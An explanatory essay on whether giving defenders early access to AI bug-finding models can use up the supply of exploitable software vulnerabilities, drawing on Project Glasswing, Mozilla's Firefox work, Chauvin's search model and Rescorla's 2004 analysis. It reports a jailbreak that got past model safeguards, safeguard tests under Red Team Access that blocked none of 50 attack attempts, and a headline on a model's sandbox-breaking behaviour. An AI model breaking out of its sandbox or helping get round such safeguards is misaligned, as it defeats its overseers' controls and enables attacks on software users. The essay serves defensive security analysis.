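# Can Giving Defenders Early Access to AI Models Use Up the Supply of Exploitable Software Vulnerabilities?

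## Defender-first release and what depletion would mean

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break a security rule, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's computer. Most bugs are harmless by comparison. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an attack through it works in practice on a real target. Such attacks often fail because other defences block them or because the attacker needs several flaws at once.

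In 2026 a few AI developers had models that could find vulnerabilities, and build working attacks on them, better than nearly all human specialists. Because attackers could use these models too, some developers adopted defender-first release, in which they give a capable model to selected defenders before releasing it more widely, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers have equal tools. Whether this can work depends partly on whether finding and fixing bugs shrinks the supply of exploitable vulnerabilities, which security researchers were already disputing before these models existed. Some hold that it does, while others hold that the supply is so large, and new code renews it so quickly, that the fixes hardly matter.

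### The life of a vulnerability

Nearly every vulnerability starts as a programmer's mistake, in new code or in a change to old code. It immediately joins the latent stock, which is all the vulnerabilities present in a body of code at a given time, found or not. It can stay there for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the AI company's defender-first programme, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that encodes and decodes video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

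An attacker who finds a flaw will keep quiet and use it, but a defender has to check it before reporting it, since many suspected flaws turn out to be false alarms or duplicates. This checking takes human work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, describes the process for the company's scans of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse, often maintained by volunteers). Staff or an outside security firm reproduce the fault, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix before they write to the maintainers.

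That report is private. By long-standing convention, the finder publishes the flaw 90 days later, or about 45 days after a fix appears if the fix comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on a developer who might otherwise ignore the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's own deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The target becomes 30 days for the two highest grades of severity, 45 days for the rest, and seven days for any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it.

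The wait matters because a patch repairs the source code and leaves every running machine as it was until somebody installs it. Publishing a patch also gives something away: an attacker who compares the old code with the new can often work out where the mistake was. Security people have separate names for the periods before and after the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix available yet. An N-day has a published fix that some users have not installed, the N standing for the number of days since the fix came out. (Anthropic defines zero-days more narrowly, as flaws unknown to the software's developers. The two definitions disagree about a bug that the developers have heard of and not yet repaired, which is still a zero-day in the sense used from here on.)

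Anthropic's model built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The exploit would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials a browser uses to recognise a bank's real website. The flaw was a zero-day until the developers patched it, and since then it has been an N-day on every device whose owner has not installed the patch.

### Project Glasswing

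On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Eleven outside partners joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to scan their own code and the open-source code that others depend on, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely within the year.

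Anthropic's argument for defender-first release rests on a forecast. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Until then, defenders would have what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* also calls a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one.

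Anthropic has stated two aims for the early-access period. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a window in which to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. To meet that aim, defenders need only fix the flaws that attackers would soon have found. In its June announcement, Anthropic had expressed a more ambitious hope, for "a permanent advantage for defenders". That advantage would last after attackers catch up only if the supply of flaws stays low or defenders keep gaining from each new model, for example by checking code before they ship it, as many partners already do.

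On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware far better represented than before. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

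A week later, Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 for everyone, with safeguards that hand certain requests to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, with some of those safeguards lifted. In August, Anthropic also began letting enterprise customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security, a product that returns findings and suggested patches but doesn't let users prompt the model directly. Anthropic reasoned that someone who can receive only a patch has little chance of steering the model towards an attack.

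On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models for vetted security staff. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company still restricts access because the ability that helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. The public models therefore block most cybersecurity work. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sort applicants by the kind of work they do. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own side's systems, with permission, to test them.

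| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (simulated attacks), exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
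| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Glasswing's existing members move into Specialized Access. Anthropic reserves that tier for teams that do authorised testing the Red Team tier would still block, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients must apply again. Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits to everyone.

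In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports Anthropic's results from testing its safeguards against multi-stage attacks at different access tiers. With the ordinary public model, the safeguards blocked every attempt on the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as with no safeguards. Preventing misuse in the upper tiers therefore depends almost entirely on vetting applicants.

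The newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users, and organisations can apply for Mythos. Fable's classifiers (programs that screen requests) block requests for penetration testing and exploit generation, and the older Opus 4.8 answers them instead, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security.

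In April, defenders had a head start because nobody outside the programme had the model. By November, attackers could subscribe to the same underlying model on the day of its release, and only the safeguards kept them from using its offensive skills. The head start now lasts only as long as those safeguards hold and no rival releases an equal model without them. Safeguards can fail. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June the US government used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's restrictions. The two models returned around 1 July with a new classifier.

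OpenAI runs a comparable scheme. Its Trusted Access for Cyber verifies a defender's identity and then relaxes the model's refusals for authorised work, as OpenAI explained in May. By August the company's Daybreak security project had separate Blue and Red tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the latest model, which is trained to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope its users set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported on 5 November that the model went first to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused.

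### Three meanings of "using up"

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to an October announcement by Anthropic cited in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Two days after that announcement, Anthropic (2026) introduced a broader effort called the Cyber Mission and conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The two statements are consistent because "using up" vulnerabilities can refer to at least three quantities, and a count of found bugs measures none of them.

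The latent stock is a property of source code, so it falls when a developer fixes a flaw or deletes the code that contains it, whether or not anyone outside knew of the flaw.

The number of unfixed bugs on running machines includes each flaw once per installation, so one flaw in a program on a million computers is one item in the latent stock but a million in this count. A patch lowers the number only when people install it, and a machine that nobody updates keeps its flaws long after the developers have fixed them.

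The attacker's arsenal is smaller than either. It consists of the vulnerabilities that a particular attacker knows of and that are still unfixed on the machines they want to attack. It can grow overnight without any change to the code if the attacker gets a better tool for finding flaws, and it can shrink when a defender happens to fix a few of the vulnerabilities in it. Depletion means a lasting fall in either the latent stock or the attacker's arsenal, and one can fall without the other.

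Suppose a program contains 1,000 exploitable vulnerabilities and runs on 100 machines. An attacker who wants to get into those machines knows ten of the vulnerabilities. Defenders get early access to a model, use it to find 50 vulnerabilities, and fix them all. Because the model and the attacker both tend to find the easier ones, eight of the attacker's ten are among the 50.

| | Before | All 100 machines install the fixes | Only 60 machines install them |
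|---|---|---|---|
| Latent stock in the source code | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Unfixed bugs, added up over all machines | 100,000 | 95,000 | 97,000 |
| Attacker's arsenal | 10 | 2 | 2 on the 60 machines; 10 to 52 on the other 40 |

If everyone installs the fixes, the latent stock falls by 5 per cent and the attacker's arsenal by 80 per cent, so counting only the flaws left in the code understates the benefit. This result assumes that defenders tend to find the same flaws as the attacker and that every machine is patched. If the defenders' 50 finds had been a random draw from the 1,000, they would have included, on average, only 0.5 of the attacker's ten, and the arsenal would barely have shrunk. On the 40 machines that lag behind, all ten old flaws still work, and the attacker can now study the patches for the other 42 that the defenders found. At worst, the arsenal on those machines grows from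 10 flaws to 52.

The example covers a single round of fixing. Over time, the latent stock obeys a simple piece of bookkeeping: the stock next year equals the stock now, plus the vulnerabilities introduced during the year, minus those fixed. In symbols,

S(t+1) = S(t) + I(t) − F(t),

where S(t) is the latent stock at the start of year t, I(t) the number introduced in that year and F(t) the number fixed. Finding a bug appears nowhere in the equation and counts only once it leads to a fix. A fix that brings in a new flaw adds one to both I and F and leaves the stock where it was. The stock falls only in years when F exceeds I, and it levels off when the two are equal. If programmers in the invented case add 60 new vulnerabilities in the year that defenders fix 50, the stock rises from 1,000 to 1,010, while the attacker still loses eight of ten known flaws.

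The arsenal has an account of its own:

A(t+1) = A(t) + L(t) − C(t).

Here A(t) is the attacker's arsenal at the start of the year, L(t) is the number of usable flaws the attacker learns of that year by searching, buying or reading patches, and C(t) is the number the attacker loses because the target machines install fixes. When attackers get a model equal to the defenders', L rises sharply. A head start reduces that rise by letting defenders remove flaws that the attackers' new model would otherwise have found.

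Whether early access can deplete either quantity depends on four factual questions. The first is how often separate searchers find the same bug, which is called rediscovery or collision. This determines how many of the defenders' fixes remove flaws that attackers know or soon will. The second is whether repeated searches of the same code find less each time. If they do, the flaws that kind of search can find are running out, though a stronger model may find others. The third is how fast code churn, the adding and changing of code, introduces new vulnerabilities. This is the size of I, and if I is large enough, the latent stock never falls, however good the search. The fourth is how many of the bugs that defenders find get a fix that reaches real machines. F stays small if few bugs are fixed, and a fix takes nothing from attackers until it is installed.

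## The case that the bugs are finite and can be found

On 21 April 2026, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that the browser's newest version fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. He argued that defenders could now find all the flaws in software like Firefox, and so could beat attackers outright after decades in which neither side had won.

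### Holley's argument

Holley begins by explaining why attackers and defenders had fought to a draw. A browser exposes so much code to hostile websites that no team could check all of it, while an attacker needs only one gap. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. But every layer of defence has bugs. Rewriting decades of old code in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, would mean stopping all other work and would still leave other kinds of flaw. Companies like Mozilla therefore settled for making exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford one, and those few would be reluctant to waste it.

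Attackers also had an advantage in how they searched for bugs. Defenders relied heavily on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing works well on some parts of a program and badly on others. The best human researchers find bugs that fuzzers miss, mostly by reading and reasoning about the source code, but they are few and the work is slow. A defender has to spread them over the whole browser, while an attacker can pay one to spend months on a single component and recover the cost with one good bug.

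Holley thinks models have closed this gap. His team had spent years studying the work of top researchers and judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as those researchers. They knew of no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could handle and the model couldn't. Cheaper discovery also helps attackers, but it helps defenders more, because the cost of searching everywhere had held them back and that cost has fallen sharply. Attackers had an advantage because they could pay for one very expensive search, but that search gains them little if defenders have already found the same bug cheaply.

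The last step is about the supply itself. Holley's team also saw no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and he rejects the prediction that future models will uncover kinds of vulnerability beyond human understanding. People designed Firefox in modules so that other people could reason about whether each part was correct. Its complexity therefore has a limit, and so, he concludes, does its supply of defects. (He adds that this could stop being true if AI-written code outgrows human understanding.)

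Holley writes that "the defects are finite", but that is true of any program, however many defects it has. His conclusion holds only if there are few enough for defenders to work through and the model finds nearly all of them. His evidence is his team's judgement of the kinds of bug one model can find in one product, and a model that can find every kind of bug can still miss individual bugs. Mozilla's engineers were more cautious a few weeks later in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), where they wrote that they had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs and that their scans still concentrated on files and functions chosen by human judgement and automated signals.

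One of the engineers' results does support Holley's optimism. In earlier years, several researchers had escaped the Firefox sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Instead of fixing such bugs one by one, Mozilla froze prototypes by default. In the logs of their AI searches, the engineers saw many attempts to escape the same way, which the frozen prototypes had blocked. A design change can remove a whole class of vulnerabilities at once, including those nobody has found.

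### Chauvin's search model

Timothée Chauvin reaches a similar conclusion in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (June 2026) by comparing what an attacker and a defender find when they search the same code for vulnerabilities. The attacker is left with the vulnerabilities that they found and the defender missed.

For most of the history of computing, skilled labour was scarce, so attackers and defenders each examined only a small part of the code, which Chauvin would call a sparse search. If they choose where to look independently, they rarely look in the same place, so the defender fixes almost none of the bugs the attacker has found. Fuzzing did not change this much, because somebody has to set it up for each part of a program. Chauvin notes that many critical projects have very low coverage even on OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

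AI makes it practical to search most of the code. Thomas Ptacek's essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, does this. He downloads a project and runs a short script that asks a model, once for every source file, to find an exploitable vulnerability starting from that file. Nobody has to guess in advance which files are worth an expert's time. Carlini's team used Claude Opus 4.6, a model that came before Mythos Preview, to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Chauvin points out that if defenders searched this way and found every vulnerability, attackers would have no zero-days left.

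An example shows what happens short of that limit. Suppose again that a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and that every machine installs every fix. If defenders fix a share *d* of the vulnerabilities and the attacker independently finds a share *a*, the attacker's arsenal is 1,000 × *a* × (1 − *d*).

| Situation | Defenders fix | Attacker finds | Attacker's arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse search by both sides | 2% | 2% | about 20 |
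| Dense search by defenders only | 75% | 2% | 5 |
| Dense search by both sides | 75% | 75% | about 188 |
| Defenders find nearly everything | 98% | 75% | 15 |

While only defenders have the better tool, the attackers' arsenal falls from 20 to 5. Once attackers get the same tool, it rises to 188, even though defenders have fixed three quarters of the bugs. If both sides always find the same share of the bugs, the arsenal is largest when that share is half, and it returns to its original size only when the share reaches 98 per cent.

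These figures assume that the two searches are independent, but Chauvin doubts that they would be. He thinks attackers and defenders who run the same model over the same code would probably find many of the same bugs. If defenders had already fixed everything the attacker's model can find, the third row of the table would show an arsenal of zero. But attackers can try to search differently, as Chauvin notes they already do with fuzzing by concentrating on code they know nobody else fuzzes. Defenders therefore win in this model only if they find nearly everything or reliably find what attackers find.

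The 75 per cent in the table is the middle of Chauvin's own estimate. He thinks that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods such as fuzzing where people had already used them, probably found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. He calls this his best guess, since nobody knows how many severe vulnerabilities that code contained. He predicts from it that no future model will ever find as many latent vulnerabilities as Mythos did. For the reviewed code, this follows from his estimate if Mythos, rather than the earlier tools, made most of the finds, because at most 30 per cent would remain for all later models. The estimate doesn't support the same prediction for code that nobody has searched or written yet.

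### Searching code before release

Even a thorough clean-up raises the number of fixes (F) only temporarily, and the latent stock grows again if programmers keep making mistakes at the old rate. Searching every change before release keeps down the number of new vulnerabilities (I) every year. Chauvin expects new code to ship largely free of vulnerabilities once developers do this.

Fixing a flaw before release also avoids the danger that attackers will learn of it from a published patch before users receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this danger in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. With $1,000 of computing, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on Firefox. Chauvin thinks AI bug-finding will favour defenders in the long run, but he expects a rough 2026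 and 2027 because the present clean-up mostly concerns software that people already run.

Developers can also search each change to their code before attackers see it, at least when they don't work in public, and a single change is small enough to search thoroughly. They can do this even when attackers have an equally good model, so the benefit would outlast the head start from early access.

In May, Mozilla's engineers said they would soon scan each patch as it entered the Firefox code, and they expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. In November, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) confirmed that Mozilla was still using leading models to find and fix security bugs.

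In August, a post on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, described how AI could eventually reach the end of the backlog of flaws in thirty years of old software, which is more than human researchers could ever find. Developers would meanwhile use the same models to clean new software before release, and discovery would peak and then fall. The writer admits that this may be misplaced optimism. He also makes the important exception that better models could still find new flaws in the same code after the backlog is gone.

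### Whether each new model will find subtler bugs

If each generation of models finds bugs that the previous one could not, searchers will never finish the backlog. Carlini gave some reason to expect this when he said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that he saw no immediate end to the models' improvement over the next 6 to 12 months.

*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for reporting flaws), uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose one search finds 800 vulnerabilities and a second, equally hard search finds 720 more. The second search finds a tenth fewer, which suggests that each search finds a tenth of the vulnerabilities present, and that the code held 8,000 at the start. In HackerOne's example, this is 25 times the estimate from an older, weaker method. That method was finding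 fewer flaws each time because it was running out of those it could detect, and it could not detect most of the flaws in the code.

Holley replies that human understanding limits how subtle a bug in human-designed software can be. Chauvin argues that a flaw can be extremely hard to exploit and still be easy to see. He says severe vulnerabilities are very often simple to spot for anyone who is looking for them and reading the right code. He includes injection flaws, in which a program runs an attacker's input as a command, and most errors that corrupt a program's memory. On this view, Mythos found thousands of flaws that earlier models had missed largely because nobody had ever searched most of that code.

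One of the bugs Mozilla published fits this description. Firefox stored a number describing a table's layout in a field that could hold values only up to 65,535, and a web page with more rows than that could overflow it. A tiny test triggers the bug, yet fuzzers had missed it for years. Another bug, which had been in the code for a minor page element for 15 years, fits the description badly. Triggering it required a combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser. Mozilla chose its examples somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show which kind is more common.

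Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, gives broader evidence for his view. Across 21 large organisations, published vulnerabilities in the two highest grades of severity ran 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. According to the paper, much of this rise may come from a surge in spending on searches, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid to run them. Evidence from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, also supports his view. After its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. If stronger models always uncovered a deeper layer of severe flaws, curl should have yielded more, though one unusually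 well-kept program is weak evidence for a general rule.

Work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, fits Chauvin's estimate less well. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University used the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that a newspaper had credited to Mythos as their benchmark. According to WeLiveSecurity, the team found about 300 with older GPT models. The total rose to about 600 when they organised the models' work into better workflows, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. This partly supports Chauvin, since weaker models found many vulnerabilities when used well. But even if the team's 1,000 included all 479 of the Mythos finds, Mythos had found fewer than half of the flaws now known. The two totals may count different things, and Chauvin's 70 to 80 per cent covers only severe flaws, so the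 comparison doesn't refute him. It does show that better use of existing models can keep uncovering more vulnerabilities, even without a new generation of models.

His forecast has been more accurate for Firefox. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities there (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). That is well below the spring total, as he predicted, but seven months of AI-assisted fixing had not removed all of Firefox's vulnerabilities.

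Chauvin himself names three kinds of severe bug that may not be easy to see. One is the race condition, in which the result depends on the exact timing of two events. For example, if an online shop receives two requests at once to use the same discount code, it may check both before recording that the code has been used, and so apply the discount twice. Kettle wrote in *Smashing the state machine* (2023) that he found it "extremely challenging" to identify such bugs by analysing code alone, and advised testers to send a running website many simultaneous requests. Another is the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have filled it with their own data. The release and the later use can be far apart in the code, and neither looks wrong by itself.

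Models now find both kinds of bug. Mozilla's examples include a 20-year-old use-after-free and a race condition. The search exposed the race condition by sending thousands of items to one of the browser's networking features, which lengthened the time in which the race could happen. Mozilla's system lets the model write and run test cases, so it can test a suspicion about timing much as Kettle advised human testers to do. These finds weaken two of Chauvin's exceptions, but they don't show how many such bugs remain.

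His third exception is cryptographic protocols, the rules computers use to agree on keys and prove their identity to each other. The rules themselves can be flawed, so a program can follow them perfectly and still be insecure, and checking its code for mistakes won't reveal the problem. Chauvin says he is least sure how much further better models could go with this kind of flaw.

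## The case that fixing bugs barely reduces the supply

Holley and Chauvin both assume that attackers would eventually have found the bugs that defenders fix. The security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He pointed out that an attacker may never find a given bug, whereas publishing a fix reveals it to every attacker. He then looked for evidence that years of finding and fixing bugs had left programs with fewer vulnerabilities. He found very little, even though he had chosen assumptions that favoured bug-hunting wherever he could.

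### What it costs to report a bug

Rescorla's model follows a bug through six events. A developer releases a program containing the bug, somebody discovers it, and the discoverer may exploit it privately with a few associates. Then somebody publishes a description, attackers in general start exploiting the bug, and the developer releases a fix. The order can vary, but Rescorla assumes the description and the fix come out together.

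If a defender finds the bug first, nobody exploits it before it is announced. Attackers learn of it from the announcement, and break-ins increase as word spreads, especially once someone circulates a ready-made attack tool. Break-ins decline when enough owners have installed the fix or attackers have moved on to newer flaws. If an attacker finds the bug first, secret break-ins come before the announcement and usually continue until a victim notices. Rescorla cites an estimate that this takes about a month. The developer then publishes a fix, and the same public phase follows.

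If somebody is bound to find the bug, it is therefore better that a defender does, because this avoids the cost of the private phase. But a defender who has just found a bug can also keep quiet. If no attacker ever finds it, nobody breaks in at all. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker rediscovers it. Reporting the bug brings on the public phase for certain, while silence brings on both phases with probability *p*. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

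*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost.

If the public phase of an attack costs $10 million worldwide and the private phase $1 million, reporting is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of rediscovery, is above 91 per cent. The threshold falls to 50 per cent if the two phases cost the same, and to 10 per cent if the private phase costs nine times as much. Rescorla thought the private phase was probably cheaper, since few attackers take part and defenders would soon notice break-ins on a large scale. On that view, reporting is justified only when rediscovery is very likely.

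The calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without revealing it. Rescorla thought this might be possible for closed-source software, though he had heard persistent rumours that attackers were already analysing patches to find the flaws they fixed.

### Estimating the chance of rediscovery

Nobody had good measurements of *p*, so Rescorla inferred it from how fast people find bugs. He assumed that every undiscovered vulnerability in a program is equally likely to be the next one found. In that case, *p* cannot exceed the share of the program's vulnerabilities that anyone ever finds. If a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and people find 100 during its lifetime, a bug just found has at most a one-in-ten chance of being found again.

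The total is unknown, but the pace of discovery gives a clue to it. When the latent stock is small, each fix leaves noticeably fewer bugs to find, and discoveries slow down. When it is enormous, they continue at the same pace. Rescorla used the Goel–Okumoto model, a standard tool for studying software reliability, in which the expected number of finds per month at time *t* is

N × b × e^(−bt),

where N is the number of vulnerabilities at the start and b sets how fast people find them. Fitting this curve to past discoveries yields an estimate of N. If the discoveries show no slowdown, the estimate is effectively infinite, and *p* is close to zero.

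His data came from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability database run by the US standards agency NIST. He kept only programs that had at least 20 recorded vulnerabilities and whose release dates he could find, which left 1,678 vulnerabilities. He treated each release of a program separately so that new code in later versions would not hide a fall in the number of vulnerabilities left in the old code.

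For each of four releases, he counted the vulnerabilities found in each quarter after release and looked for a trend. A negative number in the table means discoveries were slowing. The last column gives the chance of seeing a trend at least that strong if the true pace were constant. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5 per cent before they call a trend real.

| Release | Vulnerabilities | Change in finds per quarter, each quarter | Chance if the pace were constant |
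|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 59% |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 17% |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 17% |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 17% |

Next he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first entered a program, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

The decline appeared stronger when he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities that he could date, but he distrusted this result. His records ended in 2003, so a program released in 2000 could not have a five-year-old bug in them, and old bugs were bound to look rare. Taken at face value, the pooled curve implied an original total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, barely more than people had already found, and a half-life of roughly two and a half years, the time people take to find half of a program's vulnerabilities. (Another passage in the paper gives three and a half years, and the fitted curve works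 out at 2.8.) When he repeated the analysis with only severe vulnerabilities, the decline was slightly slower.

Rescorla concluded that the records gave very weak evidence that the stock of undiscovered bugs was shrinking, and were also consistent with no decline. If the stock isn't shrinking, *p* is close to zero and reporting a bug only causes break-ins. He admitted that a *p* of exactly zero was unrealistic, because different people sometimes find the same bug. He thought it more likely that people repeatedly find a few obvious bugs while the large remainder hardly shrinks.

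Rescorla doubted that reporting bugs was worthwhile even if the supply was slowly running out. If attackers eventually find every bug, reporting one prevents the private phase but brings the public phase forward by years, and people generally prefer damage to come later. Economists express this preference as a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the weight of future damage for each year of delay. With his pooled curve, in which the average wait is about four years, damage from a future attack counts for 89 per cent of its full value at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 66 per cent at a rate of 12 per cent. Reporting at once is therefore worthwhile only if a bug found first by attackers does at least 12 per cent more damage than one found first by defenders, or 52 per cent more at the higher rate. He doubted that the difference reached even 10 per cent, and suggested moving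 some effort from bug-hunting to faster patching and to recovery after attacks.

This part of the argument weakens if rediscovery is quick. If the average time to rediscovery were six months instead of four years, reporting would be worthwhile under the same calculation once attacker-first discovery did about 2 to 6 per cent more damage. A defender who expects attackers to have an equally good model within a year is much closer to that case than to the one Rescorla studied. He also limited his conclusion to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of bug, and wrote that automatic discovery "may very well be worthwhile".

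### The critics of 2004

Rescorla announced the paper in January 2004 on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, and objections arrived within hours. Benjamin Franz (2004), in *Paper announcement*, disputed the assumption that private exploitation does little damage. A single worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, can do as much damage as thousands of ordinary break-ins. An attacker who built one from a secret bug could make the private phase far more damaging than the public one, which would lower the required *p*. In June, Birger Toedtmann similarly complained on a cryptography mailing list that the paper left out large-scale automated attacks. Rescorla quoted the complaint in his reply.

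Others doubted that the records could show depletion even if it was happening. Oliver Friedrichs (2004), a manager at the security company Symantec, pointed out that Rescorla had not measured how much effort went into finding the bugs or how hard they were to find. If one researcher finds 30 bugs in a large program over ten years, the program has hardly improved, but if 200 researchers find 30 in a small program in one year, they may have removed most of its bugs. In the early 1990s, Friedrichs wrote, common internet programs such as sendmail contained blatant buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold. By 2004 researchers were finding only subtler mistakes in the same programs, because the easy ones had run out.

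This is a serious objection, since the number of finds could hold steady while the stock shrank if the searchers grew more numerous or more skilled. Rescorla acknowledged in the paper that he couldn't measure effort. His main defence was that the overall number of finds had been fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but attention could still have moved from one program to another. Some of his samples had only 39 or 51 vulnerabilities, so he could also have missed a real decline. His results are therefore weak evidence that the latent stock was not shrinking, and better evidence that any shrinkage was too slow to stand out in the records of the time.

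The critics most often challenged the assumption that people find bugs in random order. Christopher Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, noted that discoveries come in clusters. When researchers learn of a new kind of mistake, they search older programs for it, and so do attackers. The two groups are then much more likely to find the same bug than Rescorla's average suggests.

The argument continued in June on the cryptography list, where Thor Lancelot Simon (2004), a programmer, wrote that people in the same field mostly work with the same mental tools. He had often found bugs, put off publishing the fixes, and then watched colleagues find the same bugs days or months later, and sometimes somebody exploited them. Another contributor recalled an experiment by Nancy Leveson in which separate teams wrote programs to solve the same problem and often made mistakes in the same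 places. People who make similar mistakes might also overlook similar ones, though the experiment did not test this.

Rescorla answered that fairly obvious and serious bugs survive for years in popular programs. If searchers thought alike and looked in the same places, somebody would have found these bugs early. Simon could reply that people eventually find them, but Rescorla asked another critic how anyone could know that five times as many similar bugs did not remain. He also separated two claims that Simon had combined, that searchers read the same code and that they see the same bugs in it. He was willing to grant the second, but argued that there was so much code, and so little of it had been properly audited, that two people would seldom read the same lines.

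Simon then explained how a bug could go unnoticed for years and then be found by two people in quick succession. Interest in a piece of code, perhaps prompted by a new technique or a protocol change, spreads through the community like a wave, slowly at first and then faster. Someone who finds a bug early in the wave should publish a fix at once, because many others are following. Rescorla's evidence about long-lived bugs doesn't count against this account, because it concerns the years before the wave arrives. Simon expected simple studies of discovery rates to test his idea poorly, while Rescorla called it an empirical question and wanted to see it studied. Ozment (2005) studied it a year later, and the think tank RAND eventually estimated rediscovery at 5.7 per cent a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *The zero day dilemma*.

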